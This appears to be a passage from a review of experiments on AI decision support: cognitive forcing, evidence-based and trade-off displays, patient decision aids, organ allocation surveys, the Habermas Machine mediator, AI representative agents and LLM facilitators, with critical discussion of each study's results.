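People chose the adviser that matched only the reasons more often than the one that matched only the decision, by 10.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 16.2), and more often than the one that matched both, by 8.3 points (2.7 to 13.7). This doesn't establish that people care more about reasons than decisions. The other two advisers always recommended the option that a person's values favoured, so they split the support for it, while the reasons-only adviser was the only one to recommend the other option. Together those two got 60% of the choices. They differed only in their reasons, and the gap between them was 1.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. A fourth adviser that matched neither the decision nor the reasons would have shown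 whether people liked the reasons-only adviser for its reasons or for its recommendation.

The study also inferred the "matching" decision from the questionnaire, and some people may have preferred the other option all along. It measured which adviser people preferred, so it can't show whether an opposing argument based on their own values made them deliberate more or understand the trade-off better.

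People no longer reliably preferred any of the three advisers when choosing one for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job applicants. However, they had to choose without seeing what the advisers would recommend. They refused all three in 12% of cases when the adviser would only give advice and in 38% when it would act for them on the same tasks.

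## Experiments that show options and trade-offs instead of an answer

Most of the systems described so far gave people an answer, with or without reasons, to accept or reject. A system can also help people work out their own answer. Researchers have tried four main designs, which differ in what the user sees and when.

| Design | What the user meets first | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | The case, with a delay, a question or a request to decide alone | The system's recommendation |
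| Evidence for and against | The case and the possible answers | The evidence on whichever answer the user wants to examine |
| Feedback on a rationale | The case and a box for the user's own plan and reasons | Comments on that plan |
| Trade-off display | Several options, each with its results on every aim | What one option gains and loses compared with another |

Cognitive forcing still gives people a recommendation but changes how they get to it. The other three approaches leave the last step to the user, who usually has to weigh one aim against another at that point.

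### Making people think first

The best-known experiment on cognitive forcing is reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after clicking a button, making their own choice or waiting 30 seconds.

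When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 27% of the time with a forcing step. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing step recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

Over all the meals, though, forcing barely changed accuracy. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing, 56% with AI but no forcing, and 42% with no AI. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that forcing led people to ignore some good advice along with the bad, lowering their accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right.

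*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in three experiments where people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In one, people first decided alone and then saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They followed both wrong and right advice less often, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. However, people who requested a plain yes-or-no answer followed it more than people who saw it automatically, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure.

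The AI in these experiments was right 92.5% of the time, which makes it hard for a forcing step to help. For each percentage point by which people accept right advice less often, they have to reject wrong advice about 12 points more often (0.925 / 0.075) to keep overall accuracy the same. With the meal system, which was right 75% of the time, they had to reject wrong advice only three points more often. A forcing step that helps with a mediocre system can therefore do harm with a good one, unless the good system's rare errors are much more serious than the errors people make alone.

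The 2021 experiment also split people by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys demanding thought. The researchers concluded that forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more, because only that half improved significantly at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. I think this evidence is thin. Hardly anyone in either half managed the whole task when the AI was wrong, and the two halves improved about equally at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

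People found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its design by user satisfaction would tend to drop the ones that protect people from the AI's mistakes.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition, which gives some support to the 2021 conclusion. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people had to write their own response before they saw the AI's. This did not offset the harm from the AI's made-up content. People also relied on the AI more once the step was removed, which an experiment would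 miss if it ended before then.

Another approach is to ask users a question about the AI's work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to work out what would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The assumptions question reduced overreliance the most without adding to mental effort, while asking both questions may have had no benefit or even done harm. Users found the what-if question more helpful, so their ratings were again a poor guide to what reduced overreliance.

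A question about assumptions might suit the delegated analyses described earlier, where an agent decides whether to count every farm equally. But the experiment measured overreliance, not whether people could say what the alternatives were.

### A proposal for deliberate friction

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) of Delft University of Technology argue for deliberately building such obstacles into high-stakes systems. They are most concerned about people who follow a machine's advice despite having seen evidence against it. More information won't help these people, who already have the evidence, so the researchers propose "epistemic friction", meaning features that make it harder to defer without thinking.

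A Reflection Machine asks questions about a system's advice, such as why the system gave it and what the system may have overlooked. A defeater presents a reason to doubt the advice. For example, if a system suggests one diagnosis, a defeater might show the patient's blood results that fit another disease better.

Jovchevski and colleagues' paper is a philosophical argument with no experiment, so the nearest evidence comes from research on cognitive forcing, where results are mixed. They concede that friction is unsuitable when people have only seconds to decide, that answering the questions can become a formality, and that too many defeaters may overwhelm people or teach them to ignore every defeater. They think people are unlikely to defer to a Reflection Machine because it asks questions rather than stating facts.

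But a question can also push someone towards one side of a trade-off. Asking a judge whether she has considered the defendant's new job draws attention to the harm of jail, while asking about his missed court date draws attention to the risk of release. Defeaters can do the same. If a system mostly recommends detention and each recommendation comes with a defeater, an argument against it, judges may require more evidence before they detain anyone. That could be an improvement, but the tool's designer would have made that choice for them.

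### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that systems don't need to recommend anything. In what he called evaluative AI, the user picks a possible answer, asks for the evidence for and against it, then does the same for other answers. The system may still rule out unlikely answers or suggest new ones. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a version for skin images, in which users can see the evidence for and against several cancer diagnoses.

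Evidence leaves more for a doctor to decide than a recommendation does. Suppose 2% of spots like the patient's are melanomas, which is odds of 1 to 49, and an irregular border is eight times as common in melanomas as in other spots. If the patient's spot has such a border, the odds rise to 8 to 49, or a probability of about 14%. A system that displays this evidence leaves the doctor to decide whether 14% is high enough for a biopsy, while a recommendation for or against the biopsy already includes that judgment.

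*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared evaluative AI with recommendations and with explanations alone. According to *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people made better decisions with evaluative AI and took no longer. They also based their decisions on the evidence more often than with the other two designs. In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, described earlier, people who explored evidence without a recommendation were, by contrast, the slowest group.

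This is good only if the evidence is sound. In one question, all the evidence about the answer "medium" supported it, and there was strong evidence against "high". Every participant who saw this evidence chose "medium", but the right answer was "high". Leaving out the recommendation makes little difference when all the evidence points one way, and people can rely too much on evidence, as they can on recommendations.

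### Comments on a person's own plan

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared an assistant that recommends with one that comments on the user's reasoning. The study had 21 people, most with investing experience, manage a portfolio of stock funds for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old. Participants chose from 31 funds and used both assistants, in random order. RecommendAI suggested funds to buy or sell when they clicked a button. With ExtendAI, they wrote a plan with reasons, and the assistant returned the text with comments in bold on issues such as risk and overlap between funds.

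People spent an average of 17.5 minutes on the task with ExtendAI and 8.6 with RecommendAI. Writing the plan took 8.4 minutes, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

It is unclear whether the extra time led to better portfolios. People added an average of 3.0 countries to their holdings with ExtendAI and 2.3 with RecommendAI, but individual results varied so much that the gap could easily be due to chance. The balance between industries improved slightly more with RecommendAI. The researchers reported only descriptive statistics, so their conclusion that ExtendAI led to slightly better outcomes is tentative.

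With RecommendAI, 86% of people felt confident in their decision, but only 43% were satisfied after seeing how the portfolio had performed two years later. With ExtendAI, both figures were 67%. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that the drop with RecommendAI may reflect overreliance, and that people understood their risks better with ExtendAI. That is plausible, but satisfaction also depended on invented price changes, and a sensible portfolio can lose money. Nobody directly tested whether participants could explain what they had given up, such as how much growth they had traded for safety.

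Comments on a plan can also reinforce its faults. One participant admitted looking for sentences that confirmed their strategy, and people with well-developed plans said they gained little. The comments were most useful to people who were still making up their minds. This is a problem for cognitive forcing, which often makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. Committing first makes people less likely to follow a bad recommendation, but it may also make them dismiss a good objection.

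Eleven participants preferred RecommendAI and ten preferred ExtendAI. Dislike of effort may therefore be less of an obstacle when people know the subject and want to decide for themselves.

### Displaying what each option costs

A trade-off display shows people how much of one aim they must give up to get more of another, which none of these designs necessarily does. In this invented example, a county with 1,000 defendants a year compares three bail policies.

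| Policy | People jailed before trial | Missed court dates and new arrests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 60 |
| B | 250 | 90 |
| C | 300 | 100 |

Policy C is dominated, meaning another option is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. Policy B jails 50 fewer people than C and leads to ten fewer missed dates and arrests, so nobody who cares only about these two aims should choose C.

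Choosing between A and B requires a value judgement. Policy A prevents 30 more missed dates and arrests than B but jails 150 more people, or five for each one prevented. Choosing A therefore implies that preventing one missed date or arrest is worth jailing at least five people, while choosing B implies that it is worth jailing at most five. Suppose the county adds a policy D, with 200 people jailed and 110 missed dates and arrests. B jails 50 more people than D and prevents 20 more missed dates and arrests, so an official who still prefers B must think that preventing one is worth jailing at least 2.5 people. Together, the two choices imply that the official's exchange rate is between 2.5 and 5.

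The display can mislead if it leaves out an option or an aim. Without B, policy C would look like a reasonable compromise, since it jails 100 fewer people than A. The table also doesn't show who is in jail, so a policy that widened the racial gap in detention would look no worse.

When there are thousands of options, people need help to find the ones worth comparing. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a chatbot for the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway that turns requests in everyday language into settings for optimisation software and then explains the solutions. In simulations, an AI agent with a hidden formula for its preferences played the decision-maker. The chatbot could guide the search towards solutions that matched the formula, but this is little evidence of how well it would work with people, who may misread a trade-off or not know what they want until they see the options.

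### Decision aids for patients

Medicine has by far the most trials of showing people trade-offs. A patient decision aid sets out a choice, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out which benefits and harms matter most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by the Cochrane organisation, covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions, such as whether to have a joint replaced. The trials compared aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing extra.

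| Outcome | Effect of the aid | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 10.6 to 13.2 |
| Accurate view of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 1.61 to 2.34 |
| Informed choice that matches the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely | 1.44 to 2.13 |
| Consultation time, aid used beforehand | 3.0 minutes shorter | 7.8 shorter to 1.9 longer |
| Consultation time, aid used during the visit | 1.5 minutes longer | 0.8 to 2.2 longer |

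If 30 in 100 patients would make an informed choice that matched their values without a decision aid, about 52 would do so with one. The reviewers have only moderate confidence in this result from 21 trials, but high confidence in the results on knowledge and accurate views of risk. Patients with aids also felt clearer about their values and were less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. They regretted their decisions about as much as other patients did.

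These trials measured understanding directly, which few of the AI experiments did. They suggest that better understanding takes little extra time with the doctor. But patients who used an aid beforehand spent time on it at home or in the waiting room, so the whole process may have taken longer.

Most of these aids are leaflets, videos or websites with fixed content, not AI, and the review's search ended in March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Experts can check a leaflet once for everyone, but a chatbot may describe the same operation differently to each patient. The trials are strong evidence that showing people a trade-off is better than usual care. They are only indirect evidence that it is better than telling people what to do, because they did not compare the aids with an AI recommendation.

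### Kidneys and hearts

Unlike a patient's own choice, a rule for allocating donated organs makes a trade-off for everyone on the waiting list. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) cite the scholar David Robinson's account of how the United States changed its rule for kidneys. In the early 2000s, the rule took account of time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant was expected to add. A 30-year-old usually gains more years than a 70-year-old, so critics asked whether the rule was unfair to older people. They also asked whether it ignored medical urgency and treated some demographic groups unfairly.

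Everyone affected could take part in public consultations. After 20 years and many rounds of feedback, the process produced a new rule that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the rule.

A much faster method is to ask people to choose between results. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) did this for heart transplants. Earlier surveys often asked which of two patients should get an organ, while this study showed people two sets of results for the whole system, with a column for the differences. In one pair, the second option meant 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list but 55 fewer transplants for people from disadvantaged communities.

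Each answer ruled out some possible weights for the six aims, just as choosing B over A ruled out exchange rates above five in the bail example. The 26 respondents needed about 40 comparisons each. The resulting weights correctly predicted 76% of their answers to ten further questions. The average weight was 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list and 0.04 for the distance that hearts travel. The researchers then used the average weights to design an allocation policy and tested it in a simulation based on 2019 data.

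| Result in the simulation | Current rule | Policy that puts years of life first | Policy based on people's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients at a biological disadvantage | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
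| Miles travelled per donor heart | 610 | 745 | 731 |

The policy based on the weights people gave in the survey does better than the current rule on every aim except distance. Most people would probably accept the worse result on distance, so the case for replacing the current rule hardly depends on the survey. People's values matter more in choosing between the two new policies. The one that puts years of life first gains another 0.11 years per donor, but it lowers the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points for disadvantaged communities and by 3.3 points for patients at a biological disadvantage.

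The survey is too small to settle that choice. The respondents came from academic communities and disagreed widely. The weight for patients at a biological disadvantage averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so the average may describe few of the respondents. Nobody tested whether the comparisons improved respondents' understanding or made them reconsider their views. Respondents also could not add to the six aims that the researchers had chosen with clinical experts, whereas people in the kidney consultations could object that the rule ignored something important.

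## Group agreement through statements written by an AI mediator

The heart-transplant survey averaged people's weights, so respondents never had to agree with one another or defend a view. A mediator is a person or an AI that tries to get a group to agree by writing a joint statement from its members' separate views. Members can raise any point they like and then criticise the statement. A facilitator instead guides a live discussion and may steer it.

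The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement by giving each other reasons. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, who considered political questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

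### How the system writes a statement

The procedure has six steps.

1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model takes all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
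5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several statements. The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
6. Each member privately criticises the favourite. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, which the members rank before choosing between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

Each question takes a group about 15 minutes. The members vote on statements that a simulated election has already selected. In a 2026 follow-up, which also recounts the 20-year reform of kidney allocation, Tessler and colleagues say that this simulated election did the most to produce statements that groups endorsed.

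### A simulated election with three people

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe write their opinions about bail, and the first model drafts three statements.

- **Release:** The county should release more defendants before trial, even though some will commit crimes.
- **Detain:** The county should jail more defendants before trial, even though some would have done no harm.
- **Balance:** Bail should be fair to defendants and keep the public safe.

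The second model then predicts these rankings.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Release | Balance | Detain |
| Ben | Detain | Balance | Release |
| Chloe | Balance | Release | Detain |

Each statement is one person's first choice, so counting only first choices produces a tie. A better method is to compare the statements two at a time. Ben and Chloe prefer Balance to Release, and Ana and Chloe prefer Balance to Detain. Balance beats each of the others by two votes to one, so the group sees Balance.

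Balance is also the only one of the three statements with no mention of a downside. Ana, Ben and Chloe could all sign it and still disagree about most defendants. The voting rule can't prevent this, because it uses only each person's predicted ranking of the statements.

The outcome also depends on the predicted rankings. If Ben actually prefers Release to Balance, perhaps because Release at least mentions its downside, then Release beats both of the others by two votes to one. One wrong prediction about Ben's second and third choices would therefore change the winner. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that such errors may be more common for people who don't write in standard English.

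The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which picks the statement that beats every other statement head to head, if there is one. With 16 candidates there may not be, since A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, judging each chain by its narrowest victory. It also stops near-copies from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model writes all the candidates. Suppose three people out of five favour release, but the model has drafted three almost identical release statements. If only first choices counted and each of those statements got one, a single detention statement could win with two.

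### AI and human mediators

To compare the AI mediator with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. The human mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the AI's statement in 56% of comparisons and the human mediator's in 44%.

That is a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the human mediators' 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

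Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may also have seen the AI mediator as objective because they misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* summarises their response.

The AI produced a statement within seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. This mainly saves the mediator's time, because members still have to write their opinions and read and rank the statements. The saving would matter more in a large group, since no human mediator could combine 1,000 opinions. However, the experiments tested only groups of up to five.

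Members preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64% to 68% of cases. To test whether this was only because they had put more work into it, the researchers ran a further experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system ignored them when drafting some of the statements. Members gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques, so the critiques did improve the text in their view.

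The critiques also gave the minority more influence over the statements. The researchers used software that converts text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line between "no" and "yes". If the minority's opinions are at 0 and the majority's at 1, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. The minority's average weight in the initial statements was 0.29, which matched its average share of the group, 29%. In the revised statements, its average weight was 0.36, about a quarter more than its share.

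This is good evidence that the majority did not simply dictate the statement, but weaker evidence that the statement covered the minority's concerns. Adding "where appropriate" could move a text from 0.71 to 0.64 on the line without mentioning any drawback. Although the text moved towards the minority, people's opinions more often moved towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions that began with a disagreement, and the minority in 20% to 26%.

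### How the researchers measured division

Before and after the session, members rated how far they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". To measure group agreement, the researchers subtracted the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60, one that splits three to two scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100.

Agreement scores were about eight points higher on average after mediation. When one person in a three-to-two group joins the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so the average gain equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first of the three main experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

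The score measures only consensus. Five people who all want lower taxes get 100 points, even if their reasons are incompatible. The score also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so it stays the same when someone moves from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree".

To test whether members had converged just because they learned what the others thought, the researchers had another 372 people read and rate each other's opinions with no joint statement. Agreement in those groups did not change, so reading other people's views was evidently not enough. But these people skipped the critique stage, and they could not reply to one another, so the experiment can't show whether mediation produces more agreement than a conversation.

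The benefit may not depend on AI either. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged to a similar degree when the group preferred the human mediator's statement. If that is right, having a joint statement that people like matters most, and the AI helps by writing one quickly.

The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that bias in the AI's statements caused these shifts.

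Having fewer people in prison involves a trade-off, perhaps more crime or more spending on supervision. Nobody tested whether the people who came to support the policy could name that trade-off, or the one behind any other joint statement. Group members gave their final ratings straight after the session, so it is also unknown whether the agreement lasted.

In the 2026 paper, participants often reported learning about the issue and about other viewpoints. Such reports are weak evidence, since the volunteers in Green and Chen's experiment gave accounts of how they used risk that didn't match their decisions. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra points out that the study did not measure whether people understood opposing views better or respected those who held them.

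The system doesn't supply information or check facts, and the assembly left out the expert testimony that such events normally include. If all five members of a group overlook a drawback, nothing in the procedure will bring it to their attention.

### Whether this is deliberation

Some critics doubt that this process counts as deliberation. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* accepts that AI can help people deliberate, but argues that using it to generate consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, whose moral views it includes and what kind of rationality it assumes.

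Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that deliberation is supposed to let people examine what they want by defending it to others. Users of the Habermas Machine write and rank alone, so they never have to answer another member's objection. The system takes their preferences as given and searches for the text that will best satisfy them. Palomo Hernández also argues that the design assumes deliberation is meant to produce agreement, because the system cannot conclude that the members' positions are irreconcilable.

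Palomo Hernández adds that this misreads Habermas. On this account, Habermas requires people in a discussion to be open to agreement but not to reach it, and he thinks any result should stay open to challenge.

Parts of this criticism go too far. Members do encounter each other's reasons in the joint statement, although they don't know whose they are, and their critiques change it. Palomo Hernández also calls the system's idea of fairness utilitarian, because it adds up how much each person is expected to agree. That applies to a 2022 predecessor, but the 2024 system combines rankings, so members don't gain influence by feeling more strongly.

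Tessler and colleagues answer this kind of objection in their 2026 paper, though they don't name either critic. They say that "common ground" means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which may be less than what they believe. A joint statement could therefore record both agreement and disagreement within the group. It is also only a proposal, which members can criticise or reject before anyone votes on or negotiates a policy.

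They concede that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy, but argue that it frees people from social pressure. They say it is an open empirical question whether people need that trust to stand by an agreement later. They also say they deliberately left the quality of information out of the original design, and suggest adding expert evidence or an AI that answers questions.

In the bail example, the model could draft a fourth statement: "We agree that trials should be faster, but we disagree about how many harmless people it is worth jailing to prevent one crime." This would be far more useful to a county than Balance, but the system would select it only if the second model predicted that Ana, Ben and Chloe would rank it highly. The reply therefore shows that a mediator can state a trade-off, but the critics are right that optimising for endorsement does not in itself favour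 statements that do so.

Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes that every candidate statement include a line naming the value conflicts that remain unresolved. Members could also trace each clause to the opinions behind it and challenge any that misrepresent those opinions. Nobody has yet tested this design with users, but the line on unresolved conflicts would be easy to add to an experiment like DeepMind's.

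The problem could get worse in larger groups. The 2026 paper acknowledges that statements seeking endorsement from very large groups might end up short and bland. It suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further stages. People could inspect the statements at every stage, but a drawback that most tables left out would probably not reappear later.

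### Mapping disagreement with Pol.is

On the online platform Pol.is, people submit short statements and vote on those of others. The software then groups people who vote alike and shows where the groups agree and differ, rather than looking for a joint statement.

| Statement | Support in group 1 (600 people) | Support in group 2 (400 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Send text-message reminders of court dates | 92% | 88% |
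| Release more defendants, even if crime rises slightly | 81% | 14% |

An ordinary poll would report that 54% of residents favour releasing more defendants. The map shows that this narrow majority comes almost entirely from one group, while reminders are popular with both. The map leaves the disagreement over release visible, whereas the Habermas Machine would try to write a statement that both groups could endorse.

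A map has its own weaknesses. Tessler and colleagues note that voting on separate statements can miss the reasoning behind people's views. Some residents in group 2 may fear crime, while others may think that release should depend on the charge, but their votes would look the same. The county would also still have to decide how many people to release.

### AI representatives

With both systems, people have to read and respond to every issue themselves. A more radical way to save time is to let an AI take part on a person's behalf. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. The agent can then join discussions while the user is away. It writes an opinion, proposes joint statements and ranks other agents' statements. The website uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement from the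 rankings.

Low and colleagues analysed 140 discussions with 159 agents. They measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means the texts are as alike as possible. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

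The likely explanation is that the language model filled the gaps with its own views. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites a similar earlier finding that agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings as they debated. It also cites more encouraging evidence that AI representatives can predict a person's policy choices better than the person's political orientation does.

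The evidence from the website is thin. Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and users who asked for an interview may already have had more unusual views. Similar wording also doesn't prove that the positions were the same.

Low and colleagues then compared ten ways of producing a joint statement in ten of the discussions. Two AI models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged how well each statement represented the agents compared with a plain statement that a single model had written from the same opinions. They also rated each statement from 1 to 5 on how specific and usable it was as policy. The table gives the results for the two methods at the extremes.

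| Method | Judged more representative than the plain statement (GPT / Claude) | Usable as policy (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model writes a statement, with instructions to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

The researchers conclude that representing everyone conflicts with being specific, because a statement that names a deadline or says who must act will lose some support. The same pressure favours Balance in the bail example. But how much these goals conflict depends heavily on which model judges the statements. GPT rated the specific statement as representing the agents badly, while Claude rated it almost as representative as the agents' own choice. If Claude's rating is accurate, a group could have a much more concrete statement that represents its members almost as well. None of the users judged the statements,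 so the study doesn't show which model's ratings were closer to their views.

Users could correct anything their agent wrote in their name, and a weekly email invited them to review one of its actions. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the website and had submitted an opinion, only eight revised one. The others may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote or may never have looked at it.

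An agent can join a discussion without its user knowing about it, in which case the user hasn't weighed the arguments. Low and colleagues say that people might still change their minds after reading a joint statement, but that the website can't yet distinguish a change of mind from a user correcting an agent's mistake.

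## Experiments with AI facilitators, advisers and dissenters in live groups

People in a live discussion can ask what someone means, notice who has gone quiet and talk each other out of a mistake, which they can't do with the Habermas Machine. An AI system can join such a group as an adviser that supplies ideas, a facilitator, or a dissenter that argues against whatever the group prefers.

### Whether a second person helps

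Adding a second person as a safeguard against the machine's mistakes did not reliably reduce errors in Skitka's flight task. The second student may have had little to add because both students watched the same gauges and got the same instructions.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a 2024 field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a large maker of household goods. They worked alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, so partners could offer each other different expertise. In a one-day workshop, participants took a real problem from their business unit, came up with five ideas and developed one into a proposal. Evaluators then rated the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which had involved AI.

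| Who wrote the proposal | Quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations | Share in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | – | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

Working with a partner raised average proposal quality by 0.24 standard deviations without AI, but by only 0.02 with it. Partners may still matter for the best proposals, since pairs with AI had the largest share in the top 10%, but their lead over individuals with AI fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061).

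People working alone with AI also spent an average of 16% less time than people working alone without it, and pairs with AI spent 13% less. These times appear in an early draft but not in the published article, so they deserve less weight than the quality ratings. If they are accurate, two people with AI used about twice as many working hours as one person with AI, for almost the same average quality.

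In a substantial share of the proposals written with AI, more than 75% of the sentences came from the chatbot with little or no change, while some proposals contained none of its sentences. Participants who kept the chatbot's text did not necessarily accept it without thinking, because they may have rejected several drafts first.

The step where participants picked one of their five ideas provides better evidence about judgement. Pairs without AI picked the idea that evaluators rated highest about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. People with AI still ended up with better ideas, because all five of theirs tended to be better. The researchers suggest that a chatbot's praise may make people less critical, or that people find it harder to judge ideas they did not fully think through themselves.

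Without AI, proposals from pairs tended to be either mainly technical or mainly commercial, probably because one partner dominated. With AI, more of them fell in between, and the researchers think the partners contributed more equally. But the chatbot may have supplied the balance, since people working alone with AI also wrote balanced proposals. A balanced proposal is therefore weak evidence that two people weighed technical against commercial aims. The experiment measured quality, not whether participants could say what they gave up by choosing their idea.

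### Five-minute discussions about charity

A facilitator is supposed to leave the ideas to the group. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether AI facilitators help people agree on how to spend real money. They had 879 people divide $7,200 among nine charities.

Participants worked in groups of three and completed three rounds, each with three of the charities. In each round, they divided a budget privately, discussed it by text message for five minutes, and then divided it privately again. The donations were an average of all the groups' final allocations, weighted toward groups whose members agreed more closely.

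The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three language models as facilitators. The second, with 675 people, tested two facilitation strategies using Gemini 2.5 Flash against having no facilitator. The model either summarised what members had said, or watched for problems, such as agreement without reasons, and responded with questions or prompts.

Neither strategy significantly raised consensus, but there was hardly any room for improvement because the median agreement score after a discussion was already 100 out of 100. Members had the same information about the charities, and they knew that agreeing would give their group more influence over the donations, so someone who cared about one charity had a reason to compromise with or without a facilitator. We can learn little from this result about groups with a serious conflict. The researchers also couldn't test whether facilitators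 help people agree sooner, because the five-minute limit prevented them from measuring time to consensus.

Participants nevertheless preferred the rounds with a facilitator. They mentioned inclusiveness, for example that everyone got a hearing, in 90 comments favouring the summarising facilitator and 106 favouring the questioning one. Yet participation was about as unequal with a facilitator as without one. The three members together sent an average of 14 messages per discussion with either facilitator and 15 without one.

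Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", but the evidence that people felt more included is mixed. On a five-point scale, participants rated feeling heard and understood at 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with one. The comments about inclusiveness came from people justifying a preference, so they may not reflect how most participants felt. Counting messages also misses that a facilitator could help by repeating a quiet member's point so that others take it up.

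The questioning facilitator detected missing reasons or premature agreement 636 times in 225 discussions, or almost three times per discussion. But members used words such as "because" and "therefore" at similar rates with both facilitators. Counting these words is a crude measure of deliberation, but it provides no evidence that asking for reasons led members to give more.

In the first experiment, people preferred the facilitators that wrote the most. Gemini and GPT-5 mini wrote about five or six times as many words as the three people in the group combined, while the less popular Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote about twice as many as the people did. User ratings may therefore favour facilitators that take over much of the conversation.

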